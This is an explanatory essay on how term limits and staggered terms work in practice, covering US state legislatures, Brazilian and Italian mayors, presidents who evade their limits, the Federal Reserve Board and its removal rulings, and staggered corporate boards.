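Members under term limits did behave differently. Carey and colleagues found that they felt less bound to the voters of their own district and paid more attention to other concerns. They called this a "Burkean shift", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who told his constituents that he owed them his judgment and would not simply follow their opinions. *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, by Carey, Niemi and Powell, reports the same pattern in an earlier survey of nearly 3,000 legislators, conducted just as the limits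 were starting to take effect. Members spent less time securing public money for projects in their own districts and gave more weight to the needs of the whole state and to their own consciences.

The gap between legislators in states with and without term limits probably reflects a real change, even though it is based on their own accounts. Few politicians will admit to ignoring their consciences, but both groups had the same reason to flatter themselves. It is less clear whether the change is good, because a member who no longer fears the voters can ignore a reasonable complaint as well as refuse to fund a wasteful local bridge.

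### What California's legislature stopped doing

California passed one of the strictest limits, Proposition 140, in 1990. It allowed six years in the Assembly, the lower house, and eight in the Senate, with a lifetime ban afterwards. Cain and Kousser (2004), in *Adapting to Term Limits*, used the legislature's own records to measure what changed, so their evidence complements the surveys.

They first asked whether newcomers could do the job. They calculated a "batting average" for new Assembly members, the share of their bills that passed, and compared the class of 1986 with the class of 1996. The two classes had about the same average in their first year and improved at a similar rate. Bills did not become narrower or simpler.

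Term limits damaged work that depends on knowing what happened before. Cain and Kousser followed 1,920 bills through four sessions and found that committees in both houses had become much less likely to stop a bill. Other members also rewrote more of the committees' work later in the process. Senators nearly doubled their "hijacking" of Assembly bills, in which they replace a bill's contents with something else.

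Legislative control of the executive branch weakened most. In California the governor drafts the budget and the legislature can rewrite it. Cain and Kousser went line by line through three areas of spending over four budget cycles and found that legislators under term limits changed far less of what the governor had proposed. Legislators also asked agencies for much less follow-up information about how they were carrying out the budget, and ordered fewer and narrower investigations by the state's auditors.

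These findings agree with the 50-state survey, in which Carey and colleagues found that governors and the bureaucracy had gained influence over legislation. The two studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. The survey relies on opinions, and the California records, though objective, come from only one state.

In California, Proposition 140 limited legislators' terms and also cut the legislature's spending on staff. Most of the cuts fell on professional, nonpartisan staff, who could have told a new member what an agency had promised three years earlier. Some of the decline in oversight may therefore come from losing them, and a state that limited terms but kept its experts might see a smaller decline.

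### Do lobbyists gain or lose?

Critics have long predicted that term limits would strengthen lobbyists. New members know little about most of the subjects they vote on, and a lobbyist who has worked on insurance law for twenty years can explain it to them. Surveys in several states suggest that members of high-turnover legislatures know less about policy and procedure.

But lobbyists also sell access, which depends on personal relationships, and turnover destroys these. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that when a US senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator lost more than $180,000 in revenue on average. A builder who has built a relationship with an official suffers a similar loss when that official moves to another post.

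Researchers can use state registers of lobbyists to test which effect is stronger for lobbyists who work for many clients at once. These lobbyists tend to advertise whom they know, because a friendship with the speaker is useful to a hospital, a brewery and a bank, whereas knowledge of hospital law is useful only to the hospital.

The test treats each client as a point and links two clients if they share a lobbyist. With *g* clients there are g(g − 1)/2 possible links. If *E* of these links exist, the density of the network is

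Δ = E ÷ [g(g − 1)/2].

If twenty clients have three links between them, the density is 3/190, or about 0.016. If one lobbyist represented all twenty, the density would be 1. The average density across the states rose from 0.017 in 1989 to 0.032 in 2011, so lobbying became more concentrated among lobbyists with many clients.

Density was lower where more legislators were new. States that adopted term limits also had less of this kind of lobbying than otherwise expected. The data cover all the states over 28 years, so the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to one state.

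The critics could still be right, because the measure tracks how clients share lobbyists, not how much lobbyists influence the law. A well-connected lobbyist may lose the ability to get forty clients access to legislators at the same time as a specialist who works for one industry gains influence over members who know nothing about it. Term limits seem to protect fairly well against influence through friendship but poorly against influence through expertise.

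### Party leaders and campaign money

Researchers disagree more about what happened to power inside the legislature. In the survey by Carey and colleagues, majority-party leaders and committee chairs lost influence. A speaker who must leave soon cannot promise a member a good committee post in five years' time or threaten to withhold one. Cain and Kousser found that California's Assembly speakers had less than two years to have an impact, but concluded that leaders were still central to the legislature's work.

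Both sides have looked for evidence in campaign donations. Apollonio and La Raja assumed that interest groups give most to the legislators who can do most for them, so donations show who has power. They collected donations to incumbents running for office in the eight states they studied, using one election before the limits took effect and one after, and similar years for the states without limits. The data covered more than 110 party leaders and 175 committee chairs. Average donations fell in the states with limits, both over time and compared with the other states. Party leaders also lost part of their fundraising advantage over ordinary members.

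Cain and Kousser, by contrast, found that California's party leaders, committee chairs and other members received about the same shares of the money in 1996 as in 1986. The dates may explain some of the disagreement. In 1996 the limits were just taking effect in the Assembly, and they did not take full effect in the Senate until 1998. Apollonio and La Raja used California's 2000 election, when the limits were in full effect in both houses.

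Reformers had predicted that term-limited seats would be worth less to donors, and the fall in average donations supports that prediction. But Cain and Kousser found that interest groups were giving California's legislative leaders ever larger amounts, and that term limits had not made fundraising less of a burden for members.

Donations fell less in the upper houses. Apollonio and La Raja had expected this, because experienced legislators move there when they reach their limit in the lower house. Of the 80 members of California's Assembly in 1990, 21 later won seats in the Senate, while only one of that year's senators moved to the Assembly. This made the Senate the more experienced house, and its members could rewrite the Assembly's bills.

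### Polarization and party control

Cain and Kousser used voting scores from the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, to test whether term limits had made California's legislators more extreme. Members first elected in 1996 were no further from the centre than those first elected in 1986. Members also tended to become more partisan the longer they stayed, which suggests that limits might slightly reduce partisanship. However, Olson and Rogowski concluded in 2020 that term limits had increased polarization in the states. Their finding deserves more weight because they could draw on many more years under limits, while Cain and Kousser had data from only one state soon after the change.

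Term limits were also a party strategy. *Out with the Old, In with the Republicans?* (Butcher, 2025) describes how Republicans took up the idea when Democrats held long-standing majorities in Congress and many state legislatures. The party included term limits in its 1988 and 1992 national platforms, and Republican politicians founded most of the early campaign groups. They expected to win some of the seats that Democratic incumbents would have to give up.

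Early studies found that term limits had hardly any effect on party control, except perhaps in Arkansas. Butcher later examined data from all 50 states between 1992 and 2018. Republicans gained seats in most of the states with limits, but the gain was not statistically significant at first. It became stronger over time.

A delay makes sense because it takes several elections for every long-serving member to leave, but it also gives other causes more time to affect the results. Rural and southern voters were moving towards the Republicans in these years whether or not their states had limits, and this shift is difficult to separate from the effect of the limits. The safest conclusion is that limits removed an advantage that incumbents had, which helped whichever party was already gaining support in the state.

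### The reformers' case and the critics'

Term limits can solve a problem that voters cannot solve district by district. Long-serving members gain influence and can bring more money home, so each district has a reason to keep its own veteran even if everyone would be better off with fewer veterans. A limit makes all the districts give up their veterans together. Evidence that members under limits care less about winning spending for their districts supports this argument, as does the finding that lobbyists' connections lose some of their value. Limits have stayed popular, and about 70% of Americans favoured them in a 2009 poll.

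Critics can point to the decline in oversight, which is among the best-documented effects of term limits, and to a less obvious effect on elections. Butcher notes that incumbents in states with limits rarely face serious challengers, since an ambitious rival can wait a few years for an empty seat. Voters may therefore have less chance to remove a bad member before the limit arrives.

Term limits are meant to prevent abuse by legislators who have become too comfortable, but they can make abuse in the executive branch harder to find, because legislators are also supposed to watch the governor and the agencies. In 2000 California's insurance commissioner, Chuck Quackenbush, resigned while the legislature was investigating his dealings with insurance companies. Cain and Kousser concluded that the investigation succeeded because of the skills of particular legislators, and that a less experienced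 legislature might not have all of those skills.

### Power moves to those who stay

When only one of two rival bodies has to change its members regularly, the other tends to gain influence. In a lower house with two-year terms and a six-year limit, if everyone serves the maximum, a third of the members start each session with no experience, a third with two years and a third with four, for an average of two years. An agency's finance director, by contrast, may have prepared fifteen budgets. The director knows which figures are unreliable and which promises the agency broke last time, while members can learn this only by asking someone, often the director.

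Governors gained power relative to legislatures, even though many have term limits too, because they could call on people who stay. A new governor inherits departments full of experienced officials who draft the budget and answer to the governor's office. Legislators had fewer such people to call on, particularly in California after it cut the legislature's expert staff.

One remedy is to give the legislature permanent experts. Cain and Kousser recommended more training for new members and a larger role for California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which studies the budget for both houses. Influence may then pass to the experts. The earlier survey by Carey and colleagues found signs that legislative staff might be among those gaining power. Athens had a similar problem with public slaves and contractors, who knew more about the work than the annual boards that inspected it. Still, a legislature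 can dismiss its own analysts but not the governor's.

Another remedy is to let members stay longer in one house. Cain and Kousser proposed replacing California's separate limits with a total of 14 years, which a member could spend in a single house. California's voters chose a 12-year version in 2012. CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2025) explains that Michigan's voters did the same in 2022. Michigan's new rule cut the maximum career from 14 years to 12 but doubled the time a member could spend in the lower house. If everyone in a house with two-year terms serves all 12 years there, the average member starts a session with five years' experience instead of two. The finance director still has more experience, but some members will now remember the last few budgets.

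### Who may change the limit

Legislators have an interest in longer term limits, and they also know the drawbacks of short ones best. In Nebraska, members may serve two consecutive four-year terms and must then sit out for four years. The state has only one chamber, so they cannot move to another. In May 2025 they voted 39 to 10 to put a measure allowing a third consecutive term on the November 2026 ballot, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Potential third term for state senators approved*. Voters had rejected the same change in 2012 by 64.6% to 35.4%.

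Supporters of Nebraska's proposal, including the state's chamber of commerce and its bankers' association, argued that constant turnover leaves lobbyists and unelected staff as the only people who remember how things work. If short terms gave business lobbyists an advantage, one might expect these groups to prefer them. Their support for the proposal fits the evidence that lobbyists lose something when familiar members leave, though they may have other reasons, such as wanting more predictable laws.

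In 2022 North Dakota's voters adopted a limit of eight years in each chamber and barred the legislature from proposing any change to it. In 2025 legislators nevertheless approved a ballot measure that would have let members serve all 16 years in one chamber and would not have counted partial terms. They argued that voters would still make the final decision.

Two people who had sponsored the original limit challenged the measure. On 25 June 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it was unconstitutional and ordered officials to leave it off the ballot, as Carmenaty (2026) reports in *North Dakota Supreme Court tosses ballot measure, finding term limits proposal unconstitutional*. The clause protected North Dakota's limit from the people the limit binds because judges were willing to enforce it. It also blocked a fairly modest change that might have left the legislature with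 more experienced members. Anyone who wants that change will now have to collect signatures for a citizens' initiative.

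## Presidents and mayors: the last term and the refusal to leave

The economist Robert Barro (1973) and the political scientist John Ferejohn (1986) built models of elections that help explain the last-term effect. In their models, politicians work hard for voters because they want to stay in office, so they have less reason to do so in a term that must be their last.

### An example with a dishonest mayor

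Ferraz and Finan (2011) use a model of this kind to study Brazilian mayors in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*. The example below simplifies their model.

Suppose half of all candidates for mayor are dishonest. In each term, a dishonest mayor gets one chance to steal, and the amount is equally likely to be anything up to $100,000. Voters notice every theft, vote out the thieves and re-elect everyone else. The pay and prestige of a second term are worth another $20,000 to the mayor.

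In a last term, a dishonest mayor takes whatever is on offer, which averages $50,000. In a first term, stealing means giving up a second term worth $70,000 ($50,000 in expected theft plus $20,000 in pay and prestige), so the mayor steals only when more than that is on offer. This happens 30% of the time, and the average theft is then $85,000, so the expected first-term theft is $25,500.

| | Share of mayors who are dishonest | Expected theft by a dishonest mayor | Average over all mayors |
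|---|---|---|---|
| The only term allowed | 50% | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| First of two terms | 50% | $25,500 | $12,750 |
| Second of two terms | 41% | $50,000 | $20,600 |

The hope of a second term makes dishonest mayors hold back, and the election removes some of those who do not. Of every 100 new mayors, 50 honest ones and 35 dishonest ones win a second term, so the dishonest share falls to 41% among second-term mayors. In the long run, the city loses about $16,400 per term if mayors may serve twice and $25,000 if they may serve only once.

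First-term mayors steal less than second-term mayors only because they expect a second term. If voters replaced every mayor after one term, all mayors would behave like those in the first row of the table.

### Brazilian mayors and a lottery for audits

Brazilian mayors may serve two terms in a row and can return only after a break. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. Officials held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited journalists and political parties to watch. For each municipality drawn, 10 to 15 auditors spent about a week checking accounts, inspecting building works and talking to residents.

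Ferraz and Finan read the reports on 476 municipalities and added up the money lost to rigged contracts, embezzlement and inflated prices. In the town of Itapetinga, for example, officials advertised contracts for school lunches one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time.

Under first-term mayors, 5.5% of the audited money was lost to corruption, compared with 7.4% under second-term mayors. When Ferraz and Finan compared similar municipalities in the same state, the gap grew to 2.7 percentage points. They estimate that the average second-term mayor stole about $55,000 more.

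The lottery meant that politicians could not choose who was audited. It did not decide which mayors were in their second term, and these mayors differed from the others in more than their prospects. They had already won re-election, and they had had longer to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan tested these explanations in several ways:

- They compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won the previous election with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. Such towns should otherwise be much alike. The gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the statistical method, though some of these estimates were imprecise.
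- They compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and who were therefore probably just as able as politicians. The gap was 4 points.
- They compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who had already been mayor some years earlier. The gap was 3.8 points, so inexperience does not seem to explain why first-term mayors stole less.
- They counted breaches that voters would hardly notice, such as keeping poor records. First-term and second-term mayors committed about equally many. If mayors simply became worse with practice, these breaches should have increased too.

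The gap was almost 10 points in towns with no local radio station or newspaper, but only 1.4 points in towns with local media. Ferraz and Finan suggest that better-informed voters remove more of the corrupt mayors before they reach a second term.

Ferraz and Finan accept that their data cannot fully rule out learning. The third comparison has a weakness, because a mayor who returns after years away may have lost touch with friendly contractors. When the researchers added first-term mayors who had just served on the local council, the gap fell back to 2.7 points and became less certain. Some of the extra corruption may therefore come from relationships second-term mayors had built, which is the harm term limits are meant to prevent.

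### Two effects among American governors

Studying American governors is one way to separate the two benefits of elections in the example. *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995) covers governors from 1950 to 1986 and finds that taxes and spending changed when a Democratic governor could not run again. When Besley and Case later added data up to the mid-1990s, the effect of term limits had faded, and they could not explain why.

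Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, found a likely reason. In the 1950s, most governors with a term limit could serve only one term. Nearly a third of the states later allowed two, and today only Virginia bars governors from serving consecutive terms. Governors in their final term used to be newcomers, but now voters have usually re-elected them after seeing their first term.

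Alt and colleagues therefore made two comparisons. They compared first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not, which measures the effect of wanting re-election. They also compared governors in their second and final term with governors limited to one term. Neither group could run again, so a difference between them should reflect selection by voters and experience in the job.

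Both effects appeared, and they were of similar size. Governors who could run again had higher economic growth and lower taxes, spending and borrowing costs, and so did governors who had already won re-election. Higher growth and lower borrowing costs are easier to count as good results than lower taxes and spending, which voters do not always want. A one-term limit gives up both benefits, while a two-term limit keeps the first during a governor's first term and the second during the next.

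A term limit may even help voters judge politicians. *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* argues that politicians who badly want re-election hide their real preferences. A two-term limit gives them less reason to do so in their first term, so voters can more easily remove those they disagree with. In the paper's model, this can leave voters better off than having no limit.

### Italian mayors and their contractors

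In Brazil, every mayor in a second term had also reached the limit, so the mayors who had been in office longer were also the ones who could not run again. Italy introduced a two-term limit in 1993 but did not count terms that had begun earlier. Some mayors therefore reached the limit in their second term and others in their third or later. Coviello and Gagliarducci (2016), in *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, used this difference to study 28,058 public works auctions between 2000 and 2005.

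One study compared towns where the mayor had narrowly won another term with towns where the mayor had narrowly lost. An extra term reduced the number of firms bidding for contracts by about 11%. Firms bid by offering a discount on a maximum price, and the winning discount was nearly 6% smaller. The largest share of contracts going to any one firm rose by about a quarter. Comparing mayors first elected just before the 1993 reform with those first elected just after it gave similar results.

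The extra cost was small, about €3,400 on an average project of €540,000. Coviello and Gagliarducci have no direct evidence that mayors took bribes. An experienced mayor might have paid more for better builders, but projects under long-serving mayors also finished later, which makes that explanation less likely. Newly elected mayors were more likely to replace the official who ran the auctions, which may have disrupted some officials' close ties to builders.

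In Italy, Coviello and Gagliarducci found little sign of a last-term effect. Mayors who could not run again attracted about 10% more bidders than other mayors, after allowing for time in office. These mayors still had a reputation to protect, since 46% of them later won another post in the same town, such as a seat on the council, and 6% won one at a higher level. In Brazil, only 9% of second-term mayors ran for higher office, and 12% returned as mayor at the election after the break.

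The last-term effect therefore seems to depend on whether an official's career ends with the term. Mayors at the limit ran better auctions in large Italian cities, where they had a better chance of moving up, and worse ones in small towns. A term limit may break up old relationships without removing every reason to behave well if capable officials can still hope to advance afterwards.

### How presidents get round their limits

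All of this assumes that officials leave when their last term ends. A national government can make a mayor leave, and judges stopped North Dakota's legislators from loosening their own limit, but a president may control the judges, police and army who would have to enforce the limit.

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, examined 234 presidential terms in 106 countries that were due to be the holder's last and to end between 2000 and August 2018. They found 60 attempts to get round the limit, of which 40 succeeded:

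| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Persuade the courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Put an obedient successor in office | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and start counting again | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents openly ignored the constitution, and leaders who had first come to power in democratic elections made 46 of the attempts. An amendment makes it legal to stay past the original limit, which leaves opponents without a legal complaint.

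China removed the term limit on its presidency from its constitution in March 2018, when President Xi Jinping still had five years left. The ruling Communist Party had published the change two weeks earlier, along with several others. Of 2,964 delegates to the national legislature, 2,958 voted for the package and two against. Versteeg and colleagues left China out of their count because Xi's second term had not yet ended, but he began a third in March 2023. Neither the country's constitution nor the party's had limited his terms in his more powerful posts, as head of the party and of the armed forces.

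El Salvador's constitution barred a president from serving two terms in a row. In May 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party used its new majority in the legislature to dismiss the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber and appoint replacements. Four months later the new judges ruled that he could run again if he stepped aside six months before the next term began. He took leave, put an aide in charge and won the 2024 election with about 85% of the vote.

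On 31 July 2025 El Salvador's legislature voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited presidential re-election and to lengthen the presidential term from five years to six. Until that January, when Bukele's party removed the requirement, an amendment had needed the approval of two successive legislatures, with an election in between. Future elections will take place under a president who has chosen the judges, though supporters of the change said that voters would still decide who governed.

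### Why some attempts fail

In July 2002, Malawi's president, Bakili Muluzi, fell three votes short of the two-thirds majority he needed to abolish his term limit. According to Versteeg and colleagues, he had bribed politicians and banned some public gatherings, and his party's youth militia had threatened opponents. Eight members of his own party campaigned against the amendment and voted no, and it would have passed if three of them had given in.

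Muluzi then asked for only one extra term, which should have been easier to pass. But by then churches, students and foreign donors had organised against him. Some businessmen joined them because they hoped to win more government contracts under another president. Opposition parties that had backed the first proposal refused to back the second, and Muluzi gave up the attempt in early 2003.

Of the 15 amendments that failed, 12 met unexpected popular resistance. In Zambia and Nigeria, members of the president's own party stopped the attempt. Senior politicians often want to become president themselves, and they can't while the incumbent stays in office.

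Courts helped presidents stay past their term limits far more often than they stopped them, and played some part in about 30% of the successful attempts. Versteeg and colleagues found only one court that had halted an attempt, Colombia's Constitutional Court, which in February 2010 blocked a referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe seek a third term. Some polls had put his approval as high as 90%, but he accepted the ruling and left office.

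Niger's Constitutional Court had ruled similarly in 2009 against President Mamadou Tandja, who wanted three more years. He replaced the judges, ruled by decree and held his referendum anyway. Soldiers overthrew him eight days before the Colombian ruling. The Colombian judges succeeded because Uribe obeyed them, or because he expected others to obey them even if he did not.

These figures may understate how much courts restrain presidents, because Versteeg and colleagues could count only actual attempts to stay past a term limit. A president who expects the judges to block an attempt may never make one.

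The army can also decide whether a president leaves office. In 2014 protesters in Burkina Faso burned down the parliament building to stop President Blaise Compaoré from extending his 27 years in power, and the military then forced him to resign. But an army can use the same power against a president who has broken no rule. Institutions that defend a term limit may also abandon it later. In 2009 the Honduran army removed President Manuel Zelaya, with the support of the legislature and the courts, on suspicion that he wanted to extend his term. Less than six years later, the country's Supreme Court abolished the term limit.

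In each successful defence, the president needed something from people who could refuse it, such as a legislator's vote or a soldier's obedience, and AI may replace some of these people.

Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that presidents with authoritarian ambitions are more likely to accept a term limit if they can return after a period out of office. During that period, the president's rivals can grow stronger. Dixon and Landau doubt that the American rule, which allows no later re-election, is the best model. Even that rule is still disputed. Mulholland (2025), in *The Twice and Future President*, discusses supposed loopholes in it after the Trump Organization began selling "Trump 2028" merchandise.

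A break from office protects a country only if the successor really governs. In 2008 Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive terms and became prime minister under President Dmitry Medvedev. He kept control and returned as president in 2012. But four of the six presidents who tried to rule through a successor failed, perhaps because successors who hold the powers of the office have little reason to keep obeying their predecessor.

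## Staggered terms: the Federal Reserve, federal commissions and company boards

Bukele's party removed El Salvador's constitutional judges all at once and replaced them with its own choices. Staggered terms are meant to slow this kind of takeover. The best-known American example is the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The president nominates its seven members, and the Senate confirms them, for 14-year terms.

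### How long it takes to name a majority

According to the Federal Reserve, one term on its seven-member board expires on 31 January of each even-numbered year. Presidents take office on 20 January of an odd-numbered year, so if no member leaves early, a new president fills one seat after about a year and another every two years after that. A one-term president fills two seats. Filling four seats, a majority, takes about seven years.

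More generally, if the first seat comes up after *f* years and the others follow every *d* years, filling *m* seats takes

T = f + (m − 1) × d.

A president who fills seats on the Federal Reserve Board only as terms expire needs seven years to name four of its seven members, because the first term expires one year after the inauguration and the next three expire at two-year intervals. If the first term expired earlier or later, it would take between six and eight years. A board with five seats and staggered five-year terms gives much less protection, because a president could name three members within two or three years.

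### Governors who leave early

Few Federal Reserve governors stay for 14 years. Brookings' *Who has to leave the Federal Reserve next?* puts the median tenure at a little over five years. If every governor left after five years, with the departures evenly spread, one of the seven seats would open about every eight and a half months, and a president could name a majority in less than three years.

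Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board*, a 2026 list of past and present members, allows a comparison between the schedule and what presidents have actually done:

| President | Terms that expired on schedule | New governors named |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | 1 | 5 |
| Carter | 2 | 6 |
| Reagan | 4 | 8 |
| George H. W. Bush | 2 | 3 |
| Clinton | 4 | 6 |
| George W. Bush | 4 | 8 |
| Obama | 4 | 6 |
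| Biden | 2 | 4 |

The right-hand column leaves out reappointments, and some of these governors had left before others arrived. Even so, Biden's four sat together from 2023, less than three years after he took office. In 2014, a run of resignations meant one president might fill five of the seven seats at about the same time. Conversable Economist's *Turnover on the Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2014) points out that the board is not supposed to work this way.

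Some governors leave for ordinary reasons. Many are professors whose universities hold their jobs for only two or three years, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Federal Reserve Board vacancy*. Chairs also usually leave the board once they are no longer chair.

An early departure does not change the timetable, because the replacement serves only the rest of the old term. How much a president gains from a vacancy therefore depends on how much of the term is left. When Adriana Kugler left the Federal Reserve Board in August 2025, her term had less than six months to run, so Trump gained little time by filling the seat.

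Governors can also slow a president's efforts to gain a majority on the board by staying in their seats. Jerome Powell's time as chair ended in May 2026, but he remained on the board, where his term runs until January 2028. By then Trump had appointed three of the seven members, Kevin Warsh (the new chair), Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, and needed one more for a majority. The Democrats then won the Senate in the November elections, and Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects them to block nominees they consider too close to the White House. A governor whose term has expired may stay until a successor takes office, so Powell could remain on the board after January 2028 if the Senate refused to confirm a replacement.

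### The power to fire

Appointing a majority of a board's members does not guarantee control of them. Trump made Powell chair in 2018, then attacked him for years over interest rates. Powell could ignore the attacks because the law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause".

Staggered terms do little if a president can dismiss members at will, because the president does not have to wait for terms to expire. The president does not always need the Senate to confirm replacements either. If a president has three allies on a board of seven, dismissing two of the other four members gives the allies a majority of three to two, even if nobody fills the empty seats.

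In 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could remove a postmaster. The ruling, *Myers v. United States*, suggested that presidents had broad power to dismiss officials. Nine years later the justices limited that power in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy differences, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The court ruled unanimously for the executor, reasoning that the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's.

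Congress gave similar protection to the members of dozens of agencies. From the 1980s, however, the justices increasingly suspected that the FTC's work was purely executive. After returning to office in 2025, Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials, including both Democrats on the FTC. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president. It counted the Federal Trade Commission's work of making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power, and concluded that the president must be able to dismiss the people who do it. The dissenters replied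 that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress had relied on independent commissions since 1887.

The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but the president can probably now dismiss members of most similar commissions at will. The law still staggers their terms, which may have some effect because a president has to dismiss a member openly instead of letting a term run out, and the Senate still has to confirm a replacement.

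Congress has other ways to slow a takeover. It could set a minimum number of members for a commission to act, so that a president who emptied the seats would also stop its work. Or it could require more than a simple majority for decisions. If the president's party held three of five seats, a four-vote rule would mean the party needed at least one other member's vote. Either rule would also make it easier to paralyse a commission that was doing its job well.

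### The fight over Lisa Cook's seat

The court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a second ruling on the same day. In August 2025 a federal housing official had accused Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs until 2038, of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. She denies the accusation. Trump declared her dismissed five days after the official published it. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111 years.

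In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices allowed Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, to stay in office while her case continues. They were the three dissenters from *Slaughter* and two members of its majority, Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. The five held that Congress may protect the governors from being fired without cause, because the Federal Reserve follows a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the 1790s.

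The government argued that "cause" covers any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, which would include doubts about her integrity. Cook argued that private conduct before she took office could not count. The court rejected both positions and required a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Judges should ask whether the accusation shows that someone is unfit, or whether the president is trying to get a more congenial replacement.

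Roberts also explained that a low threshold for removing a governor would do harm even if no president ever used it. Almost anyone has made a mistake that could serve as a pretext, and a governor would know this when deciding how to vote. Indian politicians got obedience from civil servants in much the same way, through the power to transfer them.

The court ruled for Cook because Trump had given her no proper notice and no chance to answer the evidence. It did not decide whether the accusation against her met the standard, and it left him free to try again. In October 2026 he set up a committee of three of his own officials to investigate her. Cook refused to attend its hearing, scheduled for December 14 (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026; 24/7 Wall St., *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14*, 2026). Her lawyer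 called the committee a façade for a decision already made. Cook was still in office in early December.

If Trump removed her and her seat stayed empty, his appointees would hold three of the six filled seats. They would have a majority only if another governor also left or the Senate confirmed his choice to replace her.

Control of the Board of Governors would not give a U.S. president complete control of interest rates. A committee of twelve sets them, and five of its votes belong to presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks. Each bank's directors choose its president, but the Board of Governors has to approve the choice. Because the five-year terms of all twelve regional presidents expire together instead of being staggered, a hostile majority on the board could refuse to reappoint many of them at once, though no board has ever done so. In December 2025 the governors unanimously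 reappointed eleven, and the twelfth had already announced his resignation.

### Why a bidder has to win twice

Many companies also stagger their directors' terms, but in a company this can protect managers from the owners. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and supervise the chief executive. A bidder can normally buy a company against its directors' wishes by making an attractive offer to the shareholders. Since the 1980s, directors have been able to stop this with a "poison pill", a plan that would make the purchase ruinously expensive by letting all other shareholders buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a certain level. Only the board can withdraw the pill, so a determined bidder has to replace the board.

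If all the directors face election every year, a bidder can win control of the board in one election. A staggered board usually has three classes, and one class is elected each year for a three-year term. On a board of nine, a bidder who wins the first election gets three seats and is still outvoted six to three. Winning again a year later gives the bidder six seats and a majority. The total wait is *f* + 1 years, where *f* is the time in years until the first election, so it is between one and two years depending on when the bid begins. The bidder has to keep the money available all that time and persuade the shareholders twice.

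As at the Federal Reserve, staggered terms work only if nobody can get round the timetable. If shareholders can dismiss directors without cause, or add seats to the board and fill them, a bidder does not have to wait for directors' terms to end. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, call a staggered board "effective" when it has closed off such routes.

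Bebchuk and colleagues studied hostile bids for American companies from 1996 to 2000. No bidder won control of an effective staggered board through elections. According to NBER's *The Powerful Anti-takeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), a summary of their paper, such a board raised a target's chance of remaining independent from 34% to 61%. Shareholders of the companies that stayed independent did worse than if they had accepted the bid, and directors did not make up for this by negotiating higher prices at the companies that were sold. Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that effective staggered boards lowered returns to shareholders of target companies by 8% to 10%.

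Shareholders had approved many of these boards, but usually before takeover law made them so powerful. In a follow-up described in Harvard Law School's *Study suggests staggered boards hurt shareholders*, the same researchers found losses even when most directors were independent of management.

### The Airgas takeover battle

In 2010 Air Products, a maker of industrial gases, tried to buy its competitor Airgas. At Airgas's annual meeting in September, Air Products' nominees won three board seats, and Airgas's chief executive, Peter McCausland, lost his. The remaining directors enlarged the board and put him back on it. Shareholders had also voted to hold the next annual meeting in January, which would have shortened the wait for the next board election from a year to four months. A Delaware judge upheld the January date in October, but the state's Supreme Court overruled him in November.

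The first ruling also weakened staggered boards at other companies, and the second restored them. In 2013, Cohen and Wang compared share prices around each decision to see how investors valued such boards. The price movements suggested that investors expected staggered boards to reduce a company's value. Amihud and Stoyanov objected in 2016 that some versions of the analysis gave no statistically significant result. Cohen and Wang reported in *Reexamining Staggered Boards and Shareholder Value* (2017) that the finding held in a wide range of further tests.

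The Airgas case gives some support to the other side. The three directors whom Air Products had nominated looked at Airgas's prospects and agreed with their colleagues that Air Products' final offer of $70 a share was too low. The bid failed in February 2011. In November 2015 Air Liquide agreed to pay $143 a share, more than double that offer. The stock market had risen by about half in the meantime, so Airgas shareholders did well by waiting. One company proves little, however, and McCausland's return to the board shows how easily directors can protect a colleague while defending the company.

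### The case for staggered boards

Many studies comparing companies found that those with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Partly because of this research, big investors such as BlackRock and Vanguard came to favour annual elections. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe later challenged the evidence from these comparisons.

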